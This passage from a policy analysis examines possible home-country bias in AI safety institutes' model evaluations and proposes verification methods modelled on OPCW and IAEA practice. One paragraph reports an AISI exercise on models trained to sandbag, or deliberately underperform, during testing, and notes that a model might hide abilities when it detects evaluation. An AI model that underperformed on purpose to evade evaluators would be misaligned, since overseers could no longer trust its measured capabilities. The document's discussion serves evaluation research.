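The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, claimed more than these figures support. In the announcement, he called the report an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI had tested only three foreign models, all from one company, so its results showed nothing about models from France or Canada, for example.

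Hartford's *The Demonization of DeepSeek* called the report "a political hit piece disguised as science". Hartford develops open models with the usual refusals removed, so he also has an interest in the argument. He objected that CAISI hadn't tested open models such as Llama or Mistral, hadn't looked for American bias in American models, and had used private benchmarks that nobody else could run. He attributed DeepSeek's weak safeguards to a smaller safety budget.

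He overlooked gpt-oss, an American open-weight model that CAISI did include. The reason for the weak safeguards also makes little difference to a bank choosing a model, because a thief can exploit them either way. His point about American bias is stronger. A test that covers only Chinese propaganda will find most of it in Chinese models, and cannot detect when a model repeats the US government's claims.

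### Later tests of Chinese models

CAISI's next four reports on Chinese models are more balanced. The table lists each report's main finding beside a result that a Chinese developer might have emphasised.

| Published | Chinese model | American comparison models | Main finding | Result that favours the Chinese model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss | Behind the leading American models | Beat gpt-oss on seven of eight benchmarks |
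| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | About eight months behind the frontier | Cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and others | Level with GPT-5.2, released six months earlier | Never hijacked by publicly available attacks |
| July 2026 (with AISI) | Kimi K3 | Several, mostly unnamed | Well below the best American models on cyber tasks | Ahead of GLM-5.2 |

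The Kimi K2 Thinking report is still worded with some slant. CAISI called the model "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1, and acknowledged in half a sentence that it had advanced the state of the art among open-weight models. Readers have to work out from the scores that Kimi had overtaken OpenAI's open model. But CAISI did publish the scores, and it reported that the model was heavily censored only in Chinese. The model's answers in Chinese matched about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, compared with 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic.

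The dispute over DeepSeek V4 Pro is mostly about the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own figures put the model level with American models about two months old, while CAISI (2026) put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. On six of CAISI's nine benchmarks, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored within about five points of Opus 4.6, and sometimes above it. It fell well behind on the other three:

- a set of hacking challenges, where it scored 32% against 46% for Opus 4.6
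- PortBench, in which the model rewrites software in another programming language (44% against 60%)
- ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles (46% against 63%)

CAISI gives its five subject areas equal weight, so these three tests make up roughly half of the overall result. Two of them are at least partly secret, which makes it harder for developers to train on the questions. This is a good reason to trust them more than a public test, but the secrecy also prevents outsiders from fully checking the part of the report that matters most.

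CAISI says it fixed its set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop tests on which DeepSeek did well. An institute that already knew where Chinese models were weak could still design a slanted set, but there is no evidence that CAISI did, and its cost comparison suggests that it did not. For that comparison, CAISI chose the only American model that could compete with DeepSeek V4 Pro on both ability and price, and it reported that DeepSeek was cheaper on most benchmarks.

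The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that CAISI probably had a political agenda. It said CAISI's chart showed a growing American lead, whereas an index from the company Artificial Analysis showed a fairly steady one. In its text, CAISI put the lead at roughly eight months and did not claim that it was growing. According to Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps of four to 14 months.

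Eight months is therefore a normal estimate, if slightly high. Epoch AI's figures are less favourable to CAISI, putting the average gap between open and closed models since January 2026 at only four months, but they cover open models from every country and use a different mix of tests. The two national institutes agree on GLM-5.2's hacking skills. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) put them level with those of Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. That gap is within the four to seven months that AISI found for leading open models.

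CAISI also took some care to treat GLM-5.2 fairly. It first reproduced two results from the model's developer, Z.ai, to make sure it was running the model properly. For the mathematics tests it used a prompt that Z.ai had supplied, and the model's scores were 5 to 10% lower without it.

CAISI's treatment of safeguards is more open to question. It tested the ability of American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, but tested their safety with the safeguards on, as the public gets them. Each choice is sensible by itself, but a reader who combined the two sets of scores could overestimate what the public version will do, because the ability scores describe a version that ordinary customers can't use. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from its downloaded weights in both cases and warned that Z.ai's own service might give different results. An agency should ask for ability and safety scores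 both with and without the safeguards.

### What CAISI keeps private

The scores give little sign of severity, but what CAISI publishes follows a clear pattern. The centre has tested unreleased American models, yet its best-known public reports since September 2025 are all on Chinese models. Its two joint reports with AISI on unreleased American models date from 2024, before the Trump administration changed the centre's name and mission.

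CAISI and AISI also didn't name the strongest American models in the Kimi K3 assessment. Two reports on Chinese models still came out in July, after the June halt to CAISI's reports, so the halt doesn't seem to have weakened the pattern.

This imbalance has innocent explanations. Developers lend CAISI their unreleased models in confidence, while anyone can download DeepSeek's, and CAISI was ordered to publish on China. But even if every published figure were correct, a reader who had only the public record would know far more about the weaknesses of Chinese models than of American ones. The agency should therefore ask CAISI how many unpublished evaluations it has done of each developer's models, even if CAISI can't share the results.

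The planned federal review of models before release would also be selective, but in a different way, because it reportedly covers only closed models. According to TechCentral.ie, the exemption for open models is probably meant to help the US compete with China. It would benefit Chinese developers and France's Mistral as well as Meta and Nvidia, and leave the burden on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so it doesn't simply favour American firms. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, complained that it "concentrates the uncertainty" on a few companies.

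The exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds. Nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it, so a test before release is especially valuable. The US can't make a Chinese developer take part, but it could ask Meta and Nvidia to.

### Political control over CAISI's leadership

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISI. Transformer reports that the White House removed him four days into the job, partly because it was hostile to Anthropic. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials acted after realising he had worked at Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a department official said the department had decided to move in a different direction, and that other sources said this happened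 while Burns was still being brought in.

His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The administration gave no reason, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. The director of NIST took over temporarily, and by November CAISI's staff were reporting to the White House. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) said this change had raised concerns about their independence.

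Someone who used to work for a developer has a conflict of interest, and the government could reasonably have kept Burns out of tests of Anthropic's models. Because he was removed altogether, CAISI's staff may have learned that they can lose their jobs over a connection with the wrong company. None of these accounts alleges that anyone changed a test result, but a tester who has watched two directors leave in three months might well soften a report without being told to.

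The case also shows that home bias need not help every domestic firm. Anthropic is American, but the US government often opposed it in 2026. An agency that only compared CAISI's treatment of American and Chinese models would miss a bias against one American company in favour of another. It should also compare CAISI's results for Anthropic with those for OpenAI and Google.

A biased institute may also matter less than a biased government. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June export controls took it offline, but the institute's findings had little influence on the decision.

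### AISI and the developers it depends on

Britain has less reason than the US to protect a national champion. Its closest candidate is Google DeepMind, which is based in London but belongs to an American company. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced a research agreement with Google DeepMind that expands their existing collaboration, and some of AISI's senior staff used to work at the company.

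These ties give AISI a reason to be lenient that has little to do with nationality. A developer that disliked a report could stop cooperating. AISI would then find it harder to do its work and to recruit, because it uses its access to models to attract applicants. The risk is greatest for Google DeepMind, where British economic interests and AISI's need for access both favour leniency. But research agreements are a normal way for scientists to get data they couldn't otherwise study, and there is no public evidence that AISI's agreements have affected any of its tests.

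On the other side, Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before their release. OpenAI and Anthropic list several of them in their own documents. These findings are better evidence against leniency than AISI's reports on models' hacking ability, because a company may be happy for a government to announce that its model is the most powerful yet, but vulnerabilities in its safeguards are embarrassing.

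This evidence is still incomplete because the developers chose what to put in those documents. We don't know how many findings they left out, or whether AISI ever softened one to stay on good terms with a developer. The agency could compare the flaws AISI found before each release with those that outsiders found later. For example, AISI tested Fable 5 before its launch, and an Amazon researcher still found a way around the safeguards. One miss means little, since every tester misses things, but it would deserve an explanation if AISI missed noticeably more in one company's models than in another's over several years.

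Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that AISI could act as an honest broker because it belongs to neither of the AI superpowers. This is an advantage over CAISI. But AISI works much more closely with American developers than with Chinese ones, and Britain is an American ally. Its independence is therefore more credible in a dispute between two American companies than in one between an American and a Chinese company.

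### Nobody has measured the bias

No published study appears to have measured home bias in AI evaluations. The evidence on CAISI and AISI shows motives and opportunities for bias, and some selective publication, but an agency can't use it to work out how many points to add to or subtract from a score.

Home bias can be measured in sovereign credit ratings, the grades that rating agencies give to governments' debt, because several agencies rate the same countries. A researcher can check whether an agency rates its own country higher than foreign agencies do. To measure home bias in AI testing, several institutes would have to run the same test on the same American and Chinese models. Suppose CAISI, the American institute, found the American models 12 points ahead on average and Singapore's institute found them eight points ahead. The extra four points might be home bias, but they could also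 come from chance or different equipment. Two models would be too few to tell. If the difference persisted over 20 models at identical settings, chance would become an unlikely explanation.

The Network may already have some data on whether institutes favor their own country's firms. In its multilingual exercise, institutes graded answers from Mistral Large, a French model, and Gemma 2, an American one, and the French institute took part. The published results don't show which model was which, so outsiders can't check whether French graders scored Mistral more leniently. The institutes could check, but they would have to allow for the possibility that a French model really does give safer answers in French.

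### Does a home institute know its firms best?

The usual argument for home testing, and a strong one, is that an institute close to a developer gets better access and understands its models better. A developer is more willing to give a model without safeguards to its own government than to a foreign one. The institute's staff can also visit the developer's engineers, test in classified settings and use secret knowledge about weapons. A foreign tester given a weaker version of the model could be fully independent and still get the wrong result.

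But an institute's closeness to its own country's developers hasn't produced visibly better results so far. CAISI was better placed than AISI to test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, yet in their documents the two companies credit only AISI with finding vulnerabilities. Even if CAISI reports its findings privately, a foreign institute with good access can evidently find flaws that a developer has missed.

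The Boeing 737 MAX is a warning from another industry. Two crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. After the second crash, aviation authorities in China, the European Union and many other places grounded the aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the aircraft and knew it best, grounded it only after they had.

Leniency towards an American manufacturer may be one reason the FAA was slow to ground the Boeing 737 MAX. The FAA said it had waited for evidence linking the two crashes, and it grounded the plane within days of the second. The plane's certification is more worrying than the delay, because the FAA had left much of that work to Boeing's own employees. Working closely with Boeing gave the FAA access to the facts, but the agency also came to depend on the company to point out the important ones.

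An AI agency could use a home institute's access without relying on its judgement alone. For instance, the agency could choose the settings for a test of an American model, CAISI could run it, and staff from another country could read the logs. CAISI could still favour a domestic firm, but only under the scrutiny of people with no reason to help that firm.

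## Checking national results

Laboratories in both Britain and Russia analyse samples for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), even though each country has suggested that the other was behind a 2018 nerve-agent poisoning in Salisbury, England. The OPCW can use these laboratories because it regularly tests their skill, gives the same sample to more than one of them, and mixes in samples whose contents it already knows. An AI agency that has to trust tests it did not run could copy most of this procedure, although disguising a model is much harder than disguising a chemical.

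### How laboratories qualify

A designated laboratory is a national laboratory that an international body has qualified to analyse samples for it. According to the OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026), a laboratory needs accreditation to an international quality standard and either three As or two As and a B in its last three official proficiency tests. After that, it normally has to take a test at least once a year. If it does badly, the OPCW stops sending it real samples and either suspends or withdraws its designation.

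In March 2026 the OPCW had 29 designated laboratories in 24 countries, and four of the laboratories were suspended. The published grades suggest that the four were in India, Japan, Poland and Romania, since each had a laboratory with a C or D in 2024 or 2025. There is no record of any of these countries being in a dispute with the OPCW over its grades. An AI agency should want suspensions to be equally routine, so that suspending an institute for poor work doesn't look like an accusation against its government.

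The laboratories in Russia, China and Iran received an A in every listed test, while Britain's laboratory at Porton Down received one B. These grades show that a laboratory can find a chemical, but not that it would report it against its government's wishes.

The OPCW's tests are strict. A laboratory has 15 days to report and fails if it reports a chemical that isn't there, according to *Operational Requirements, Criteria and Analysis Strategy for an OPCW-Designated Laboratory* (Bekiroğlu Ataş, 2024). Other laboratories help the OPCW run some of the tests. For one test on biomedical samples, a French laboratory helped prepare the samples and a Dutch one helped evaluate the results (OPCW, 2025). An AI agency would probably need similar help from national institutes at first, and should rotate the helpers between tests so that the same institute doesn't always set the questions.

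### Splitting and coding a sample

OPCW's *Sampling and Analysis* describes how a chemist divides each sample into eight portions during an inspection. The inspected state gets one as a reference, the inspectors use two on site, and they keep five in case outside laboratories need them. The state can therefore check the result for itself, and some of the sample is left if the first laboratories disagree.

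Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the OPCW's director-general chooses the outside laboratories, and at least two must analyse the sample. Each laboratory receives three containers, holding the real sample, a control and a blank, and isn't told which is which, according to *Sample Proficiency Test exercise*, a report from Lawrence Livermore, one of the American laboratories. The control contains a chemical that the OPCW has added, so a laboratory that misses it has a problem with its method. If a laboratory finds something in the blank, which should contain nothing of interest, its equipment may be contaminated.

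The IAEA also hides the origin of its samples from the laboratories that analyse them. Its inspectors wipe surfaces in nuclear facilities with cotton cloths, which pick up dust containing traces of uranium or plutonium. The IAEA's *Swipe Check* says the agency relabels the cloths to remove the country and place, and mixes in quality-control samples that the laboratories can't recognise. The IAEA's network includes laboratories in the US, Britain and Russia.

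The relabelling matters because outside laboratories do most of the analysis. In 2021 the IAEA collected over 470 environmental samples, and 16 outside laboratories analysed about 80% of them. Wagman's *Detecting Nuclear Material Smaller Than a Pin* reports that at least two laboratories examine each sample in detail. Before taking samples, the inspectors wipe their own clothing to account for any dust they brought with them.

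### The Salisbury dispute

On 4 March 2018 a nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in England. Britain's defence laboratory at Porton Down identified the poison, and the government asked the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to check the result. An OPCW team collected its own samples, four designated laboratories analysed them, and on 12 April the OPCW confirmed that Britain had identified the poison correctly.

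Two days later Sergei Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, claimed to be quoting a confidential report from the Spiez Laboratory in Switzerland. He said the samples contained traces of a different agent, BZ, and its precursor (a chemical used to make it), and that the American and British armies had once used this composition. McLeish describes Lavrov's speech in *The Skripal case* as one of several efforts to cast doubt on the analysis.

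The OPCW answered on 18 April, in its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2018), that its own laboratory had put the precursor in the control sample, where two designated laboratories had found it. It said the precursor had nothing to do with the samples from Salisbury. Switzerland would not say whether Spiez had taken part, but said the laboratory would not have written the passage Lavrov quoted. Spiez could not defend itself because its contract with the OPCW required confidentiality, as its spokesman explained in Arms Control Law's *Novichok between opinion and fact* (2018).

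The control had worked, since the laboratories found what they were supposed to find. But the OPCW doesn't show its members the laboratories' full reports, because these could reveal which laboratories did the work. Members who were unsure whom to believe had only the director-general's word that the precursor came from the control.

An AI agency could reduce this problem by recording, before each test, which items were controls and what they contained. It would keep this list secret but publish a digital fingerprint of it. If a government later presented a control result as a real one, the agency could release the list, and anyone could use the fingerprint to check that it was the original. The agency could do this without naming the institutes that ran the test.

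### When the host state cheats

Russia's anti-doping laboratory in Moscow is a harder case because the laboratory and the government apparently took part in the deceit together. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) accredits laboratories around the world to test athletes' blood and urine. An investigation led by Richard McLaren, a Canadian lawyer, found that the Moscow laboratory had protected Russian athletes by hiding positive results. According to *The Independent Person Reports* (2018), the laboratory at the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi swapped doped athletes' samples. Russia's sports ministry directed the scheme with help from the FSB, the security service.

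McLaren reports in *Independent person WADA investigation of Sochi allegations* that investigators examined 44 samples and found scratches inside the caps of sample bottles from twelve medal-winning athletes, which suggests that someone had opened the bottles. The Investigative Committee of Russia rejects this account. It says its witnesses and its search of the Sochi building disproved the claim that samples passed through a hole in the laboratory wall, and that any doping violations were the acts of individuals.

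WADA suspended the Moscow laboratory in November 2015, 21 months after the Sochi Games, and revoked its accreditation the following April (WADA, 2016). According to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, WADA obtained a copy of the laboratory's database from a whistleblower in October 2017 and was able to make its own copy in Moscow in January 2019. A WADA committee found that hundreds of suspected positive results in the whistleblower's copy were missing from the later one, and that someone had deleted or altered the underlying files (Sports Integrity Initiative, 2019). The court ruled that Russia's anti-doping agency had failed to make sure that WADA received authentic data.

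A proficiency test would not have exposed any of this, because a laboratory has to be good at finding drugs before it can hide positive results. An insider, marks on bottles and two copies of the same records revealed the deceit. If an AI agency received signed logs continuously, as the test-ban organisation receives its data, it would already have a second copy if somebody edited the records later. It should also give institute staff a confidential way to report interference. Neither measure would detect an institute that swapped the model before the test began, as the Sochi laboratory swapped urine. To detect a swap, the agency needs to involve a second institute or have its own staff present during the test.

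### Qualifying AI institutes

An AI proficiency test could use an open-weight model. The agency would first measure the model or have several institutes measure it, then send every candidate institute the same instructions. Each candidate would have to get the model working properly, come close to the known score, find a fault planted in the test equipment, and mark a set of answers that experts had already marked.

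The agency should be less strict than the OPCW about false alarms. A sample either contains a chemical or does not, but a model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, and experts disagree about whether some answers are dangerous. If one false alarm meant failure, institutes would report only what they were certain of. A better rule would allow a few errors and check whether they all favoured one side.

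The OPCW's timetable would also be too slow for an AI agency. With two tests of this kind a year, a new laboratory needs at least a year to pass three. An AI agency could provisionally designate an institute after one pass, limit it to testing open models, and require the other two passes before it tested unreleased ones. The tasks would have to change every time, because an institute could prepare for a task it had already seen and advances in models would make old tasks outdated.

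### Hiding where a model comes from

In a blind test, the testers do not know which developer or state the item comes from. For AI, the agency could put a relay server between the tester and the model. The tester would send questions to "Model 7", and the relay would pass them on and return the answers. The relay would also give every model the same login, error messages and way of calling tools, and might slow down the faster models so that their speed did not identify them.

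The answers are harder to disguise. A model may give its name when a tester asks, although the name can be wrong, because models trained on text from other companies' chatbots sometimes claim to be one of them. The agency can instruct the model not to name itself, or have the relay delete company names, but experienced testers also recognise how a model refuses a request, lays out an answer or explains its reasoning. A model's knowledge of recent events shows roughly when its training ended. Its mistakes can also be a clue, for instance if it handles Chinese idioms better than English ones.

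The relay could rewrite every answer in a neutral style, but that would change what is being tested. This would do the most harm in tests of persuasion or dangerous advice, where the wording matters. It would matter less in a cyber test, which checks whether an attack on a simulated machine succeeds. For tests that need human marking, the agency could let one group run the model and send the answers, without names and in random order, to markers in another country.

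The agency can also measure whether coding the models hid their origins from the testers. After testing ten coded models, five American and five Chinese, the testers would guess which country each came from. If they didn't know how many models came from each country, they would get nine or more right by chance only about once in 100 tries. If they scored that high, the agency should stop calling the test blind.

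Blinding is likely to fail before a launch. If the press expects a new OpenAI model in two weeks, and an unusually capable "Model 7" arrives, the testers will know what it is. Mixing it with older models and controls would help a little. Blinding would be more useful for models already on sale, and for comparisons like CAISI's reports on Chinese models, where the tester's government had an obvious interest in the result.

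### Control models

A control model is one whose abilities the agency already knows. If an institute gives it a much lower score than expected, the institute probably used poor settings or didn't try hard enough. If the score is higher than expected, the institute's marking may be too generous.

Suppose the agency has run a control model many times on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network attack, and knows that the model finishes 60% of the time. If an institute properly runs the same model ten times, it has about a 1 in 18 chance of seeing three or fewer successes, and about a 1 in 600 chance of seeing one or none. The agency might ask about a result of three successes, but it should insist on an explanation for a result of one.

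The agency could also send an equivalent of the OPCW's blank, such as a model far too weak for the task or a simple program that types random commands. If the institute reports a success, either the test network is badly built or the scoring is wrong. The institute should run the same check on its equipment before the real model arrives, just as the inspectors wipe their own clothing. In the Network's joint exercise on agents, many of the failed tasks involved faults in the testers' own machines.

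The most demanding control is a model trained to hide what it can do. Developers might train a model this way to make it look safe, and a sufficiently capable model might underperform without such training if it could tell that it was being tested. In an exercise that AISI published in December 2025, one team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and a second team couldn't reliably identify which ones. Questioning the models failed because a good imitation of a weaker model looks just like a weaker model. Training the models on a single correct example brought out the hidden ability, but it sometimes also improved models that hadn't been trained to underperform, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything.

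An agency that gave institutes such a model should therefore not treat every miss as negligence. It could count how many hidden abilities each institute found and how many honest models it wrongly suspected. It should also note what access each institute had, because an institute with black-box access can't retrain the model and so can't use the method that worked best.

Controls work only while the institutes can't recognise them. A widely downloaded open model would be easy to identify, so the agency should retrain its controls slightly and retire them after a few uses. Developers of closed models would also have to agree to the relay, because otherwise an institute would know that any model coming directly from a developer such as Anthropic was not a control.

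### Running the same test twice

In a duplicate test, two or more institutes run the same test separately. The agency has to fix everything that could change the score:

- the exact version of the model, and whether its safeguards are on
- the instructions and tools it receives
- the token limit, the time limit and the number of attempts
- the temperature setting
- the marking rule, including what happens when a machine breaks down

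According to the AI Security Institute, the Network's guidance covers both settings and scoring. The agency should still choose the final values itself, because a low token limit, for example, can make a model look safe without anyone breaking a rule. In February 2026 NIST said that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network's discussions, and other members presumably have interests of their own.

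Two institutes that use identical settings may both miss an ability that different instructions would have brought out. After the fixed test, each institute should get the same number of extra attempts to run however it likes. If one of them brings out much more ability, the other may be less skilled or less keen to find the problem, and the agency can read the logs to see which.

Two institutes also need to be sure that they are testing the same model. The OPCW can split a sample, but a developer runs a closed model on its own servers and could give London a different version from the one it gives Singapore. The agency could compare the answers to a few hundred identical questions, which would reveal a large difference but perhaps not a small one. It should also require the developer to keep the tested version for a year, much as the OPCW holds back portions of a sample, so that a third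 institute could use it to settle a disagreement.

### How many attempts it takes

Suppose one institute reports that a model finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, and another reports six of ten. With so few attempts, the difference could be due to chance, so it doesn't show that either institute is biased.

Fisher's exact test shows why this would be a mistake. It takes the total of nine successes in 20 attempts as given and assumes that the institutes are equally good and that luck alone decided which attempts succeeded. There are 167,960 ways to place nine successes among 20 attempts, and in 62,120 of them the split between the institutes is at least as uneven as three to six. Two equally good institutes would therefore differ by at least this much about 37% of the time.

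This doesn't prove that the institutes agree, because the same figures are consistent with a true rate at the second institute anywhere from about 12 points below to 60 points above the first's. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, ten attempts at each institute would show a significant difference only about one time in eight.

To do better, the agency has to decide in advance how large a difference it wants to detect. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting it (the test's power), with a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. If p₁ and p₂ are the two true rates and p is their average, the number of attempts each institute needs is:

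n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For rates of 30% and 60%, the numerator is about 3.78 and the denominator is 0.09, so each institute needs about 42 attempts. Fisher's test is slightly more conservative than the method behind this formula, so an agency using Fisher's test should plan for nearly 50 attempts per institute.

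The number rises quickly as the difference shrinks, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. The table assumes that every attempt uses the full 100 million tokens and that a million tokens cost $5, a round number for illustration.

| True rates to tell apart | Attempts per institute | Tokens for two institutes | Cost for two institutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 60% | 42 | 8.4 billion | $42,000 |
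| 40% and 60% | 97 | 19.4 billion | $97,000 |
| 50% and 60% | 388 | 77.6 billion | $388,000 |

Ten attempts each would cost $10,000 on the same assumptions. Making 42 instead would cost about four times as much, but an agency with a budget of $100 million could afford this for 20 models a year. It would not always have enough time, since a developer may allow only a week or two before launch. Tests that need people are harder to repeat this often. In a human uplift study, each attempt may take a volunteer days, and recruiting 42 volunteers is much harder than running a test 42 times on a computer.

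The agency could learn more from fewer attempts by counting how many of the 32 steps the model completed, instead of just recording whether it finished. It could also start with ten attempts each and order more only if the gap would change its advice. It would have to set the stopping rule beforehand, because an institute that checks after every attempt and stops when it likes the result will find differences that aren't there.

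Comparing an institute with a well-measured control also takes fewer attempts, since only the institute's figure is uncertain. Home bias, if it exists, should also appear across many results. Ten attempts on each of 20 American models would give 200 attempts per institute, enough to detect an average difference of roughly 14 points, though no single model's result would be enough to show bias.

If the agency makes many comparisons, some will raise false alarms. If it compared two honest institutes' results on 20 models at the 5% significance level, there would be a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The agency should repeat any test that raises an alarm before it accuses anyone, because two false alarms in a row on the same model would happen only about 1 time in 400.

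### Putting several countries in one team

A duplicate test needs two institutes with access to the model. If only one has access, the agency can at least arrange for people from other countries to be present during the test.

The agency should pick the team. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the director-general decides which laboratories work on a case, and an AI agency's head could similarly choose testers from a list of the institutes' nominees. The host state would probably insist on being able to refuse people it considered a security risk. It should have to do so when the list is drawn up, because a government that could reject testers a week before a launch could choose the team by elimination. For an American model tested at CAISI, at least half of the team should come from outside the US, and at least one member should come from a country that is not a close US ally. No member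 should have recently worked for the developer or one of its rivals.

The team also needs rights that don't depend on the host's goodwill. The agency should supply the test software. The host and developer could inspect it but not change it, much as an inspected state may check the OPCW's equipment when it arrives. Team members should be able to see every attempt start and to choose which logs they read.

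The agency should hold the main copy of the logs, and the host institute and the developer should each have a copy. If the logs are too dangerous to leave the institute, the agency can keep their digital fingerprints and let the foreign team members read the originals there. If only the host held the logs, the agency would repeat the mistake made in Moscow, where investigators needed a whistleblower to get a second copy.

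Members of a mixed team may disagree about what they saw. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows inspectors to attach differing observations to their report, and the inspected state can add written comments. Both rules would suit an AI agency. Recording a single tester's dissent would make a report less tidy, but readers could judge the disagreement for themselves, and a host state would gain less by pressing for a unanimous text.

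### Matching checks to biases

An institute can be too lenient towards its own country's firms, too harsh on foreign ones, or selective about what it publishes, and no single check detects all three problems.

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Proficiency test | Lack of skill | A skilled institute that cheats on real tests |
| Blind test | Leniency or harshness that depends on the model's origin | Bias from testers who guess the origin |
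| Control model | Too little effort, careless marking, false alarms | Bias from testers who recognise the control |
| Duplicate test | Leniency or harshness at one of the institutes | Bias that both institutes share |
| Multinational team | Hidden attempts, pressure to soften a report | Pressure that suits every member's government |
| Registering tests in advance | Selective publication | Tests that an institute runs only for its own government |

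An agency with little money should start with registration and control models, since neither needs a second institute with access to the model. It would then add duplicate tests for the few models whose results could lead to a public warning.

All of these checks can miss a flaw in the test itself. Suppose a fault in the simulated network made its last step impossible. CAISI and AISI would both report that no model had finished, the blind testers would agree, and a control whose ability the agency had measured on the same network would score as expected. To catch the fault, the agency would need a second test of the same skill, built by people who had not worked on the first.

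The checks also assume access to the model. If a developer or its government withholds it, the agency has nothing to code, duplicate or compare.

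## Winning acceptance from China and the Global South

Suppose AISI and Singapore's institute run the same test on a new Chinese model, every check works, and both find that the model can take over a weakly defended network. China may still reject the result, because both institutes belong to a forum that China isn't in. Brazil or South Africa may believe it and do nothing, because neither had any say in what counts as dangerous. The agency has to work out what each government would want before trusting a test it didn't run.

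### China's institutions

The governments that formed the Network in 2024 left China out, as DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) recounts. In February 2025 China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) at the AI summit in Paris. Its founders include Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. According to Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, Tsinghua professor Xue Lan has introduced CnAISDA as China's equivalent of an AI safety institute, which represents China in dealings with the other institutes.

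Unlike AISI, which is part of a ministry and has its own testers, CnAISDA is a network of universities, laboratories and think tanks. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) write in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* that it faces substantial challenges at home, and AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes obstacles to turning its ambition into influence. An agency that signed an agreement with CnAISDA couldn't assume that the agreement bound the Chinese government, or that CnAISDA could obtain a model from a developer.

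Other Chinese bodies are closer to the regulators. A research centre under the industry ministry has been recruiting companies and experts to build a national safety benchmark, according to BIIA's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*. Before negotiating, the agency should ask the Chinese government which body can make promises on its behalf.

CnAISDA is at least willing to discuss testing with foreigners. In July 2026 it organised a closed-door meeting in Shanghai on evaluation and standards. More than 70 people took part, including members of delegations from the UK, the US, Singapore, South Korea and India. Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist and Turing Award winner, said there that safety depends on open methods, shared standards and "reproducible evaluations that build trust". The participants also discussed how countries might recognise each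 other's standards, according to the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026).

Yao's use of the word "reproducible" is probably the best clue to China's terms. Much of CAISI's verdict on DeepSeek's V4 Pro model rests on partly secret tests that DeepSeek couldn't repeat. Yao was speaking as a scholar, though, and the published account of the meeting mentions no offer to let foreigners test unreleased Chinese models.

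In July Xi Jinping, China's president, warned against "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, which The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* interpreted as a rebuke to American policy. He could make the same complaint about an agency that relied on findings from America's CAISI, whose job is to look for national security risks.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

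China has also founded its own intergovernmental body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. By November, WAICO had 38 founding members. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026), and the foreign ministry said China was the first to do so.

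WAICO's legal status in late 2026 is a little unclear. Klerk.ru, a Russian business site, reports that the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but that date may apply only to Russia. The members have already held a first summit in Beijing, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. An Iranian official there asked that all countries have fair and affordable access to models and computing power.

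The agreement creates a Council to take decisions and a Secretariat to carry them out. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists three priorities: helping developing countries build AI capacity, matching suppliers of AI with users, and supporting the UN. RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, adds that WAICO will harmonise technical standards and support open-source software. Neither list includes testing AI models.

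WAICO therefore isn't a rival tester yet, but it could become a rival source of standards. If its members agreed on their own definition of a safe model, 38 countries might be measuring something different from an agency that used AISI's definition. SESEC considers it an open question whether WAICO will accommodate many views or spread Chinese standards. WAICO's Council can admit other intergovernmental organisations as observers, so an AI agency should apply. Observing would take little effort and would help the agency notice early if the two sets of standards were diverging.

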